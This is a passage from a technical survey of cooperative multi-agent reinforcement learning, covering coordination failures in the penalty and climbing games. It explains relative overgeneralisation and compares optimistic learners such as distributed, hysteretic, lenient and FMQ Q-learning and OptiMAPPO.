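One agent could try to lead. Suppose agent 2 has seen agent 1 play b 100 times and nothing else. It will switch to a when its predicted probability f of agent 1 playing a satisfies 10f > 2(1 − f), so f > 1/6. Agent 1 can bring this about by playing a for 21 rounds in a row, which costs 2 per round, or 42 in total. The extra 8 per round at (a, a) repays that within six rounds. Whether such a sacrifice is worthwhile in general depends on how much the agents discount the future, and working it out exactly quickly becomes intractable. Claus and Boutilier therefore tried three simple rules for exploration, each using the joint Q-values that independent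 learners lack:

- The first rates an action by its best possible outcome, as if the partner were certain to match it. In the penalty game this gives 10, 2 and 10.
- The second multiplies that best outcome by the predicted probability that the partner will in fact match.
- The third averages the best outcome with the ordinary expected value.

With k = −10, the first rule did badly. It gives a and c the same rating whatever the partner has been doing, so the agents keep mixing them, and a pair that picks between a and c at random earns 0 on average. The second and third rules both reached an optimal equilibrium every time, and the third earned better rewards while learning. Against a partner expected to play uniformly, the third rule rates a and c at 5 and b at 1.33, whereas ordinary expected values would favour b. If the agent then expects its partner to play a 40% of the time, and b and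 c 30% each, the ratings for a and c become 5.5 and 4.5, which breaks the tie. These were preliminary experiments on a single game, and Claus and Boutilier drew few formal conclusions from them.

### The climbing game

In the penalty game the learners go more or less straight to an equilibrium. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game they approach one by stages. Agent 1 chooses the row:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
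|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

There are two deterministic equilibria, (a, a) with 11 and (b, b) with 7. Whichever one the agents end at, they usually start somewhere else. This is what agent 1's actions are worth against different partners:

| Agent 2's behaviour | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
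| Always c | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Always b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Always a | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a random partner, c is the only action with a positive average reward. For agent 2, the average rewards of a, b and c are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it prefers c even more strongly than agent 1 does. Both agents drift to (c, c), where the reward is 5.

The joint action (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could get 6 by playing b. Agent 1 won't learn this while agent 2 explores heavily, since b yields −30 whenever agent 2 tries a. If agent 2 is epsilon-greedy around c, agent 1's expected reward is 6 − 11.67ε for b and 5 − 3.33ε for c, so b becomes better only when ε drops below 0.12. Once agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 can raise the reward from 6 to 7 by moving from c to b. This comparison is even more sensitive to the −30, and agent 2 switches only when agent 1's exploration falls below about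 0.08. The agents then stay at (b, b). Claus and Boutilier's plots of a single run show this sequence over 2,500 plays, with a starting temperature of 10,000.

The table of action values also illustrates non-stationarity. The payoffs never change, but as agent 2's policy changes, the correct value of b for agent 1 goes from −5.67 to 6 to 7, and the correct value of a goes from −6.33 to 0 to −30. The more consistently the agents coordinate on b, the lower the value of the optimal action a.

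Joint-action learners follow this moving target slowly because they base their predictions on every play they have seen. Suppose agent 1 plays c for a long time and then changes to b. If a fraction f of the plays agent 2 has observed are b, agent 2 expects 7f from b and 5 + f from c. It switches to b only when f exceeds 5/6, so it must see more than five plays of b for every earlier play of c. Agents that use only a recent window of plays avoid much of this delay, and Claus and Boutilier report that it helped considerably in their first trials.

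#### Why the agents stay at 7

At (b, b), an agent that switches to a alone turns the payoff of 7 into −30. Switching to c doesn't lead to this penalty, and agent 2 would lose only 1 by doing so. *QSIM* (2026), which still uses this game as a hard test of coordination, incorrectly describes any single deviation from the local optimum as leading to the penalty.

Action a is agent 1's best reply only if agent 2 plays it most of the time. Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability x and b otherwise. Then a is worth 41x − 30 to agent 1, b is worth 7 − 37x, and c is worth 0. Action b is best when x is below 0.19, c when x is between 0.19 and 0.73, and a when x is above 0.73. Ordinary exploration keeps x far below 0.73. With ε = 0.1 for both agents, they try a simultaneously about once in 900 plays.

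In the climbing game, the optimum (a, a) is harder to reach than to keep. If both agents' greedy choice were a, it would remain the best reply for both until ε passed about 0.52, compared with 0.25 in the penalty game with k = −100.

### Relative overgeneralisation and risk dominance

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it occurs when learners end up at a suboptimal equilibrium whose actions have a higher average payoff when paired with arbitrary actions by the other agent. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2023) credits the term to Wiegand (2004) and describes the failure as overfitting to the other agents' suboptimal behaviour. The agent accurately estimates an action's average payoff with the partner it has met, but mistakenly judges the action by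 that average when the right partner would make it far better.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a smaller example. Two agents choose among A, B and C. They get 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is 9p − 6 for A and −6p for B or C, so A is the best choice only when p exceeds 2/5. A partner exploring uniformly chooses A only a third of the time, so the agents learn to avoid A, even though both choosing it gives the highest payoff.

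Game theory distinguishes risk-dominant equilibria from payoff-dominant ones. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every agent a higher payoff. To find the risk-dominant equilibrium in a game of two agents with two actions each, take what each agent would lose by leaving an equilibrium alone and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the classic stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter of hare gets 3 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant, with losses of 1 × 1, while hunting hare is risk-dominant, with losses of 3 × 3. Garrido-Merchán lists the tendency of noisy independent learners to select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the payoff-dominant one as one of the ways reinforcement learning and game theory diverge.

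The stag hunters have separate rewards. When two agents share a reward and each has two actions, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant as well. Suppose the better equilibrium gives a reward of A, the worse one B, and the two mismatches u and v. Risk dominance compares the products of the agents' losses from deviating, which are (A − u)(A − v) and (B − u)(B − v). The first product is larger because A is larger than B and neither mismatch gives more than B. In the climbing game with only a and b available, the products are 41 × 41 for (a, a) and 37 × 37 for (b, b).

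The third action drives agents away from the optimum in these games. Without C in the A, B, C example, a uniformly exploring partner chooses A half the time, which is above the 2/5 threshold, so both agents prefer A. With C, an exact duplicate of B, the partner chooses A only a third of the time, and the agents no longer prefer it. The game on which Son and colleagues tested QTRAN behaves the same way. There, A is the better choice when the partner plays it with probability above 3/8, which is true of a uniformly random choice between two actions but not among three. An independent learner's early preferences therefore depend on how many poor alternatives its partner has to explore, even when those alternatives are interchangeable.

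Attitude to risk can also decide the outcome. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses large populations of agents who revise their actions with occasional mistakes. In a symmetric game with a single population, the payoff-dominant equilibrium may differ from the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the best worst case. When it does, making the agents more risk-seeking shifts the long-run outcome from the maximin equilibrium to the payoff-dominant one. In the penalty game, b is the maximin action because its payoff is never below 0. These results are about evolutionary rules in populations and do not carry over directly to a pair of Q-learners, but they fit the pattern that a learner which gives less weight to bad outcomes is more likely to find the best equilibrium. Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners all use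 this pattern. Wei and Luke (2016) extended lenient learning to games with several states in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*.

### Five obstacles to coordination

*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, by Fulda and Ventura, proves that a cooperative team plays optimally if each agent has learned a best response to the others, each agent's best response belongs to some optimal joint action, and there is only one optimal joint action. The last two conditions ensure that each agent's best response is its part of that optimal joint action. At (b, b) in the climbing game, the first and third conditions hold but the second fails, since no joint action containing b has a reward of 11. Fulda and Ventura call this failure action shadowing.

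The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since learners in the matching game violate the third condition and still coordinate. The second condition is also difficult to use for prediction, because an agent's best response depends on what its partners are doing, which depends on how they have explored.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list five obstacles, some of which arise during learning. The first is Pareto-selection, which occurs when there are several optimal equilibria and combining actions from different ones gives a lower reward. The penalty game has this problem for any k below 10. If k were 10, all four combinations of a and c would be optimal, so each agent could choose freely between the two actions.

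The second difficulty is non-stationarity, and the third is stochasticity, meaning noise in the game itself. In a noisy version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives one of two rewards with equal probability, averaging 7. An independent learner that sees its reward for b vary cannot tell whether the variation comes from the game or from its partner.

The fourth obstacle is alter-exploration, the disturbance that one agent's exploration causes in another's learning. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1 this is 19% for two agents and 41% for five. A single exploratory move can drive another agent away from the optimum. Suppose both agents in the penalty game have settled on a with an estimate of 10, and k = −100. If agent 2 tries c once, agent 1's estimate for a falls to −1 even with a learning rate of 0.1. If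 agent 1's estimate for b is around 0, b now looks better and agent 1 abandons a, although agent 2's greedy action is still a.

The last obstacle is the shadowed equilibrium. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the lowest reward possible when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than any reward possible when one agent deviates from that joint action. In the climbing game, the team can get −30 when one agent deviates from either equilibrium, but never less than 0 when one agent deviates from (c, c). So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, including the one the agents usually end up at. In the penalty game with k = −100, (b, b) shadows the two optimal equilibria.

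### How often plain Q-learning succeeds

Matignon and colleagues also measured how often independent Q-learners with ordinary tables of values overcome these obstacles. They used Boltzmann exploration and a learning rate of 0.9, tuned the cooling schedule by trial and error for each game, and counted a trial as a success if the agents' greedy joint action at the end was optimal. Over 500 trials, the agents succeeded

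- in 100% of trials in the penalty game with k = 0
- in 97% of trials in the penalty game with k = −100
- in 16% of trials in the climbing game.

The 16% is thus a result after tuning, with 1,000 plays per trial. The 97% is a surprise after the averages worked out above, and it depends on the schedule. In a separate experiment with k = −100, Matignon and colleagues kept the learning rule and the 3,000 plays per trial fixed, and changed only the starting temperature and the factor by which it shrinks on each play. Each percentage comes from 1,000 trials:

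| Starting temperature | Factor per play | Plays until temperature reaches 1 | Optimal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | about 80 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | about 850 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | about 1,700 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | about 2,800 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | not reached | 73.39% |
| 500 | 0.995 | about 1,240 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | about 920 | 84.8% |

The starting temperature hardly matters, as the three rows with a factor of 0.995 show. The result depends on how long the agents spend cooling. With a factor of 0.9, they stop exploring almost at once and take whatever looks best after a few dozen plays. With 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so the agents are still playing a and c against each other and incurring penalties. The best schedule lowers the temperature to 1 just before the last play, but setting it requires knowing the game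 and the length of the trial in advance.

The high learning rate probably explains part of the success. At 0.9, each estimate mostly reflects the latest reward. An action's estimate rises from −100 to −1 after the agents coordinate on it once for a reward of 10, so early penalties have little lasting effect. A learner that averaged over many plays would keep an estimate near −30. With the same learning rate, the agents still failed in the climbing game.

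Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five agents. The team gets 10 if at least half the agents choose a and the rest choose c, −100 if the choices are all a or c but fewer than half are a, and 2 if at least half choose b and the rest choose c. With carefully chosen schedules and between 10,000 and 80,000 plays, plain Q-learning succeeded in every trial for every team size. When they added noise to the reward for the b equilibria, it succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five. Whenever the agents missed the optimum, they had coordinated on a suboptimal equilibrium, as one would expect from Claus and Boutilier's theorem.

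### Re-tests with neural networks

These success rates come from learners with small Q-tables and hand-tuned cooling schedules. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) reran both games with neural networks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Each episode repeats the game 25 times, so the best possible return is 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. They trained independent Q-learning for 250,000 steps with five random seeds.

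In the climbing game, independent Q-learning returned 195 on average, or 7.8 per play, with a reported spread of 67.82. If that spread is a standard deviation, both figures exactly match five runs with two at the optimum, one at (b, b) and two still at (c, c). Two successes in five is better than 16%, but five runs are too few to estimate the difference. In the penalty game, independent Q-learning was optimal with k = 0 and returned 50 at every penalty from −25 to −100. That is 2 per play, so every run with those penalties ended at (b, b).

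Success in the penalty game has thus gone from 97% at k = −100 to zero at k = −25. One likely reason is that these learners train on averages over many stored plays, including some from the early, nearly random phase. At k = −25, against a partner playing at random, a is worth −5 on average and b is worth 0.67. By the time exploration has fallen far enough for a to be a good reply to a partner that favors a, both agents are playing b. Another difference is that Matignon and colleagues' tabular learners had a schedule fitted to this game.

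Some other algorithms have the same problem as independent Q-learning. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms, including some in which a central learner sees everything during training, and all ended with a return of about 50 in the penalty game for every k of −25 or lower. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with MAPPO and HAPPO, two widely used methods that adjust the agents' policies directly. Both had a return of 175 in the climbing game, or 7 per play. A third method, HATRPO, had a return of 150, or 6 per play. That is the reward for (b, c), from which one agent could reach the equilibrium by switching its action.

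The preference forms quickly in an illustration by Zhao and colleagues. Each agent starts with a uniform policy, then repeatedly updates it to choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/2), where Q is the action's average reward against the partner's current policy. After the first update, agent 1 plays c with probability 0.96 and agent 2 with probability 0.99. Ten updates later, the agents have settled on the joint action with reward 7.

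*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a still worse result for actor-critic learners, in which each agent trains its policy using a separate value estimate. Over 50 runs, independent actor-critic agents converged to (c, c), and so did agents whose value estimates depended on both agents' actions. The two methods make the same policy updates in expectation. Even an estimate that distinguishes all nine joint actions must be averaged over the partner's behaviour before an agent's policy can use it, as with Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners.

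Adding general exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tried MAVEN, which coordinates the agents' exploration through a shared signal, and a version of MAPPO that adds noise to its estimates. Both stopped at 175 in the climbing game and at 50 in the penalty game with k = −25 or lower. Their optimistic version of MAPPO, which ignores worse-than-expected outcomes when it updates the policies, reached 275 and 250.

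## A coordination task with several states: optimistic learners

The climbing and penalty games have only one state. In a task with several, a failure to coordinate late also distorts earlier choices, because the value of each state depends on the states that follow it. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) introduced a small game of this kind. Matignon and colleagues later used it to compare independent learners, including some that give less weight to bad outcomes.

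### The game

Two agents begin in a start state, where only agent 1's action matters. If agent 1 chooses the safe action, the team receives 7 one step later, whatever the agents do next. If it chooses the risky action, the agents reach a matching state in which each chooses a or b. They receive a reward if their actions match and a penalty k if they don't, and then the episode ends. The calculations below use a matching reward of 10 and γ = 0.9. The discounted return from the start state is then 9 for the risky action if the agents match, and 6.3 for the safe action.

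The matching state is the left-or-right game with a penalty, so it has the same three equilibria: both agents choose a, both choose b, or both toss coins. Tossing coins earns them (10 + k)/2 on average, which is at most 5 because k is zero or negative. The whole game therefore has two optimal equilibria and a worse one, in which agent 1 takes the safe option to avoid the matching state, where both agents would toss coins.

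Boutilier was concerned with planning. As in the earlier example of stopping or going on, the value of the matching state depends on how the agents will coordinate there. Boutilier therefore adds the state of the agents' coordination mechanism to the state of the MDP, so that the agents can calculate whether to enter a coordination problem. Suppose the agents toss coins until they match and then repeat the matching action in every later episode. On average they mismatch once before their first match. With k = −100, a mismatch yields 107 less than going safe, and each match yields 3 more. Ignoring discounting between episodes, going risky is better only if the agents expect at least 36 matches.

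### How the later state spoils the earlier choice

Independent learners can't make this calculation, because they don't know the payoffs. While agent 2 still chooses at random, each of agent 1's actions in the matching state has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Q-learning passes this value back to the start state, where agent 1 then values going risky at −40.5 and going safe at 6.3. Agent 1 makes the start-state choice alone, so it needs no coordination there, but it still chooses wrongly because of the coordination problem one step later.

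The risky choice is better only if agent 2 is very predictable. If agent 2 picks its usual action with probability q, matching it is worth 10q − 100(1 − q), which exceeds 7 when q is above 107/110, or 97.3%. With k = 0 the threshold is 70%. In Matignon and colleagues' experiment, each agent explored with probability 0.05 throughout, so it picked its greedy action 97.5% of the time. The matching state was therefore worth only 7.25, even with a partner that had settled completely.

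The learning rate of 0.1 makes this narrow margin hard to detect. If the agents have settled on a and agent 1's estimate for it is 10, a single exploratory move by agent 2 drops that estimate to −1, as in the penalty game. If agent 1 keeps choosing a because its estimate for b is even lower, the low value feeds into its estimate for going risky, which falls from 9 to 6.1 over the next four episodes, even when the agents match in all four. Going safe now looks better, so agent 1 enters the matching state only when it explores, in about one episode in 40.

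Over 200 trials of 10,000 episodes each, plain Q-learners ended with the optimal policy in 6% of trials with k = −100 and in all trials with k = 0. Wei and Luke likewise report that plain Q-learning solved their version of the game in all 10,000 runs, and they list miscoordination as its only difficulty. The penalty therefore causes the failures, since plain learners can handle several states and a tie without it.

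In the other 94% of trials, the greedy policies that Matignon and colleagues evaluated were not a Nash equilibrium, although they describe the outcome as a suboptimal one. If agent 2 always picks the same action in the matching state, agent 1 can gain 2.7 by going risky and matching it, but agent 1's estimates were too noisy for it to detect this. Going safe is a best response only if agent 2 keeps randomising in the matching state.

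### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a learner that attributes every bad outcome to its partners' exploration and ignores it. Each agent keeps a table of values for its own actions and, separately, a current policy. It learns as follows:

1. It starts with all values at a low number, such as k in Boutilier's game, and with an arbitrary action as its policy in each state.
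2. In state s it takes its policy's action, or occasionally explores, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It calculates the outcome q = r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′).
4. **Value rule:** if q is higher than Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), it replaces the old value with q. Otherwise it changes nothing.
5. **Policy rule:** if its policy's action in s no longer has the highest value, it switches to the action that does. It doesn't switch between tied actions.

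In the matching state, suppose agent 1's policy starts at a and agent 2's at b, with all values at −100. The agents mismatch and receive −100, which changes nothing. Then agent 2 explores a, and both agents receive 10. Both raise their values for a to 10, so agent 1 keeps its policy and agent 2 switches to a. Later mismatches cannot lower either value. If both agents later explore b together, their values for b also rise to 10, but they stay with a because the values are only tied. The next time agent 1 goes risky, its value for doing so rises to 9, above the 6.3 for going safe.

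#### Why the values are right

With deterministic transitions and rewards, each agent's value for an action converges to the value of the best joint action that contains it:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max Q*(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the maximum is over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. The values must start at or below these targets, and the agents must keep trying every joint action in every state. The proof shows that the values can't end above the targets and can't end below them.

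- **Not above.** If no value exceeds its target so far, then the outcome q of a joint action is at most r plus γ times the best optimal value in s′. That sum is exactly Q*(s, a), so the update can't exceed the target either.
- **Not below.** The values never fall and have an upper limit, so they converge. Once they have, no joint action can still produce an outcome above the stored value, because the agent would then raise it. The highest value in each state is therefore at least as large as the reward of any joint action plus γ times the highest value in the state that follows. Applying this repeatedly along the path of an optimal joint policy shows that it is at least the optimal value, so each Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is at least its target.

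The first part relies on determinism. If the reward or the next state were random, a lucky outcome could raise the agent's estimate above Q*(s, a), and the agent would never lower it.

#### Why the policy rule settles ties

As in the left-or-right case, an agent's candidates are the actions with the highest value in its table. In the matching state these are a and b, and agents that choose between them at random still mismatch half the time.

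The policy rule works because all the agents see the same states and rewards. If they also start from the same value, the highest value in any state is always the same in every agent's table. When a joint action produces an outcome above that value, all the agents see the improvement at the same time, and each ends up with its own part of that joint action as its policy. The stored policies in a state are therefore always coordinated, and later ties don't change them.

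This does the same job as Boutilier's ordering convention but doesn't require the agents to be numbered or to know one another's actions. However, all agents have to use the same rule from the start, so, as Wei and Luke point out, it works only in self-play. They also warn about initial values that are too high. If the agents in Boutilier's game started with all values at 20, no outcome would ever raise a value, and the agents would learn nothing.

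Distributed Q-learners reached the optimal policy in all 200 trials of the deterministic game with k = −100 while exploring at a constant rate. They don't need a carefully tuned cooling schedule because a partner's exploration can't damage what they have learned.

### What chance does to an optimist

Matignon and colleagues also ran a version in which the safe branch pays 14 or 0 with equal odds. The average is still 7, so the optimal policy is the same. But a distributed Q-learner records 14 as soon as it sees it, and later zeros don't change that value. The safe branch then looks worth 12.6 and the risky branch 9, so these agents chose the safe branch in every trial, even with k = 0, where plain Q-learners succeeded every time.

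The value rule takes the maximum over everything that can vary. That is correct for the partners' actions, which the agents can come to agree on, but not for random rewards, whose outcomes no agent can choose. As in the noisy climbing game, an independent learner can't tell whether its reward changed because of its partners' actions or by chance.

### Degrees of optimism

#### Two learning rates

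Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's hysteretic Q-learning uses the learning rate α when an outcome is better than the agent's current estimate and a smaller rate β when it is worse. This is a compromise between plain Q-learning, where β = α, and a learner that never lowers a value, where β = 0.

One can work out where such an estimate settles. In the matching state, it stops moving on average when the increases and decreases cancel out:

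αq(10 − Q) = β(1 − q)(Q − k)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and k = −100, the estimate for the matching state settles around 0 when the partner acts randomly, instead of −45. Agent 1 still prefers to go safe, but the estimate exceeds 7 once the partner is 78% predictable, compared with 97.3% for a plain learner. With a partner that explores 5% of the time, the estimate is 9.7.

These are the percentages of trials in which each learner ended with the optimal policy:

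| Learner | Fixed safe reward, k = 0 | Fixed safe reward, k = −100 | Random safe reward, k = 0 | Random safe reward, k = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39% |

The 39% shows the limits of the compromise. With a random safe reward, β = 0.01 would make the safe branch look worth 12.7, so Matignon and colleagues used β = 0.05. The learner then values the safe branch at around 9.3 and the matching state, with a settled partner, at around 8.6. These values are close enough for the result to depend on fluctuations in the estimates. Ranking the two correctly would require β of at least 0.08, but a learner with that β is hardly optimistic. With a random partner, it would value the matching state at −39, almost as low as a plain learner does.

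#### Optimism that fades

Lenient learners start out optimistic and become realistic. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) observe in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that the rewards an agent sees depend on its teammates' current choices. Those choices are mostly poor early in training, so a bad outcome is weak evidence about the agent's own action at first and much stronger evidence later.

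Wei and Luke's version gives each action a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. The agent always accepts outcomes at least as good as its estimate, and accepts a worse one with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ sets how long the lenience lasts. With θ = 1, this probability is 2% at the start and rises to 39% after about 640 plays of the action, when T has fallen to 2.

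With several states, agents visit early states more often than late ones, so an early state's temperature could drop and its values settle before the later states have useful values to pass back. Wei and Luke therefore mix some of the next state's temperature into the current state's, which keeps agents lenient in the early states for longer.

#### Counting how often the best reward occurs

Frequency-based learners keep the best reward seen for each action and also track how often it occurs. The original method, the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ) of Kapetanakis and Kudenko, adds a bonus to an action's estimate that grows with both. Matignon and colleagues' recursive version instead rates an action at

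(1 − F) × average estimate + F × best reward

where F is the estimated frequency of the best reward. If the agents coordinate in a deterministic game, F is close to 1 and the learner is almost fully optimistic. An action that pays 14 or 0 with equal odds has F = ½ and a rating of 10.5. In the climbing game, where the optimum pays 11, that is just low enough not to mislead the agents.

#### Results in the climbing game

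Wei and Luke compared these learners over 10,000 runs each, after tuning every learner for every game. The partly random version of the climbing game is the noisy one from the previous case, in which only the reward for (b, b) varies. In the fully random version all the rewards vary around their usual averages. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the optimum:

| Learner | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
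|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| FMQ | 99.6% | 98.6% | 38.9% |
| Lenient learning | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

The plain learners' 16.6% is close to the 16% that Matignon and colleagues measured. Their recursive FMQ reached 100% in the first two versions and 58% in the fully random one, where hysteretic learners never succeeded.

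The lenient learner's lead depends on tuning. Wei and Luke set θ to 10⁷ for fixed rewards, 1,000 for the partly random game and 10 for the fully random one. Choosing θ therefore requires knowing roughly how noisy a game is before the agents play it, although θ was usually the only parameter of the lenient learner that needed adjusting.

Recursive FMQ also did best in the penalty game with more agents. When the b equilibria gave a random reward, it succeeded in 92% of trials with four agents and 94% with five, compared with 14% and 56% for hysteretic learners and 0% for distributed Q-learners. The random reward was 12 or 6, averaging 9, whereas the b equilibria give 2 in the deterministic version. The random version therefore added noise and made the suboptimal equilibria much more rewarding. Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state. A later relative, SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic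 or Neutral"), extends the idea to several states, and Wei and Luke found that it reached the optimum in 87% of runs of the fully random climbing game.

Wei and Luke used two of their own games to test whether optimism still works when the misleading values come from later states, as in Boutilier's game. When all transitions were deterministic, plain Q-learning found an optimal policy in 34% of runs, and the distributed, hysteretic and lenient learners always did. When the difficulty came from random transitions, the lenient learner succeeded in 73% of runs and plain Q-learning, which is not optimistic, in 53%. The two most persistently optimistic learners did worse, with hysteretic Q-learning succeeding in 27% of runs and distributed Q-learning in 23%.

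### Two predators and 270 actuators

Matignon and colleagues also tested the learners on larger problems. In one, two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To catch it, both must stand next to it, and one must then move onto its cell while the other stays still. A capture earns 10. If one predator attacks without support, or both end up in the same cell, the team loses 50. Moves go as intended 80% of the time.

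After 10,000 training trials of 1,000 steps, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per trial and distributed Q-learners about 25. Plain Q-learners made the fewest, and their policies were unstable. Distributed Q-learners also received the most penalties, about 6.1 per trial compared with 3.3 for hysteretic learners. They therefore lost about 305 per trial to penalties and gained about 250 from captures, so they would have earned more by standing still. WoLF-PHC, a method for general games that adjusts its policy quickly when it is doing worse than its own past average and slowly otherwise, did as well as the hysteretic learners here, although it had never succeeded in the climbing game.

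The other problem is a surface made of 270 small actuators, each of which pushes in one of four directions or does nothing. Together they must move an object to a goal for a reward of 10, with a penalty of 50 for touching the east or west edge. Each actuator learns separately and observes only the object's position and its own action. The best policies need three steps without noise. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners needed about 20 steps and touched an edge about four times per trial. Hysteretic learners performed similarly but were worse at avoiding the edges, and distributed Q-learners failed.

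Independent learning can work with 270 agents here because at most 16 of them affect the object at any time. Even those 16 have about 150 billion joint actions, far too many to store in a table. The number of agents is therefore a weaker indicator of a task's difficulty than how strongly they depend on one another and how much a mistake lowers the reward.

### Optimistic policy gradients

All these learners store values in tables. With neural networks, optimism in Q-learning also preserves the network's own overestimates. Zhao and colleagues tested hysteretic Q-learning with neural networks on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals together. The most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst play.

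OptiMAPPO therefore applies optimism to the policy update instead of the values. It modifies MAPPO, which estimates an advantage for each action taken, meaning how much better the outcome was than the team's average in that state. MAPPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. OptiMAPPO sets negative advantages to zero, which can take a single line of code. A more general form multiplies them by a number η between 0 and 1, much as hysteretic learning uses β.

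If both agents in the climbing game start by choosing uniformly at random, their average reward is −3.44. The average advantages of a, b and c for agent 1 are then −2.9, −2.2 and 5.1, so an ordinary first update pushes strongly towards c. Setting negative advantages to zero before averaging changes these to 6.0, 6.6 and 5.1, nearly level. Optimism doesn't yet favour a, but it keeps the agents from abandoning it. Once the team's average reward reaches 5, only three joint actions have a positive advantage: 6 for (a, a), 2 for (b, b) and 1 for (b, c).

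Zhao and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the modified update, but this doesn't show that the agents will reach that policy. Every other deterministic joint policy is also a fixed point of the plain gradient version of the update, because the actions the agents take under such a policy have zero advantage.

The experimental evidence is stronger. OptiMAPPO beat strong competing methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tasks were the matrix games, Overcooked layouts, and simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first on the robots because it discards what it could have learned from negative advantages. On one robot task, where six agents control a running robot, performance improved steadily as η fell. The paper leaves random rewards, the weakness of every optimistic method in this section,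 to future work.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from the theory of risk. They value a joint policy by the best return the team could get if it were allowed to deviate from that policy, minus a charge that grows with the size of the deviation. With a standard measure of the distance between two policies, the KL divergence, this value has a simple form. On the scale of rewards, an agent rates its action aᵢ at

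(1/β) ln E[ e^(βQ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ]

where the average E is over what the other agents do. Here β is the degree of risk-seeking, not a learning rate. As β approaches 0 the rating becomes the ordinary average, which a plain Q-learner estimates. As β grows it approaches the maximum, which a distributed Q-learner records. In Boutilier's game with k = −100 and a random partner, β = 0.5 gives each action in the matching state a rating of 8.6 instead of −45, and agent 1 would go risky.

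In this theory, optimism applies only to the agents' choices, and the values average over random transitions. Distributed Q-learning does not make this distinction. The practical algorithm doesn't either, because each agent estimates its rating from sampled outcomes, and the derivation has to assume deterministic transitions. An agent that applied the same formula to samples of 14 and 0 would rate the safe branch at about 12.6, again higher than a match.

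Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if every state has a positive chance of being the start state, a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. At a stationary point, no small change to the policies raises the optimistic value. The result holds because a deterministic partner always takes the same action in a given state, so the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. The method can therefore still stop at poor deterministic equilibria, such as (b, b) in the climbing game. Risk-seeking can steer the agents away from these equilibria during learning, but it doesn't help a team leave one it has already settled on.

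In a small grid world with exactly computed values, ordinary updates led two agents to a safe but suboptimal equilibrium, and optimistic updates led them to the optimum. A sampled version of the optimistic updates made less difference on a task in which two agents balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and plain Q-learning 167.1, with standard deviations of 1.6, 2.0 and 4.1. The ranges overlap and ten runs are too few to separate the methods, although Zhang and colleagues describe the optimistic method as consistently better. The clearer difference is that plain Q-learning's results varied more from run to run.

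## Agents that revise their policies in turn: best-response paths and their end points

Optimistic learners cope with a changing partner by ignoring its mistakes. Another approach is to control when each agent may change its policy, so that an agent works out its best response while its partners' policies stay fixed.

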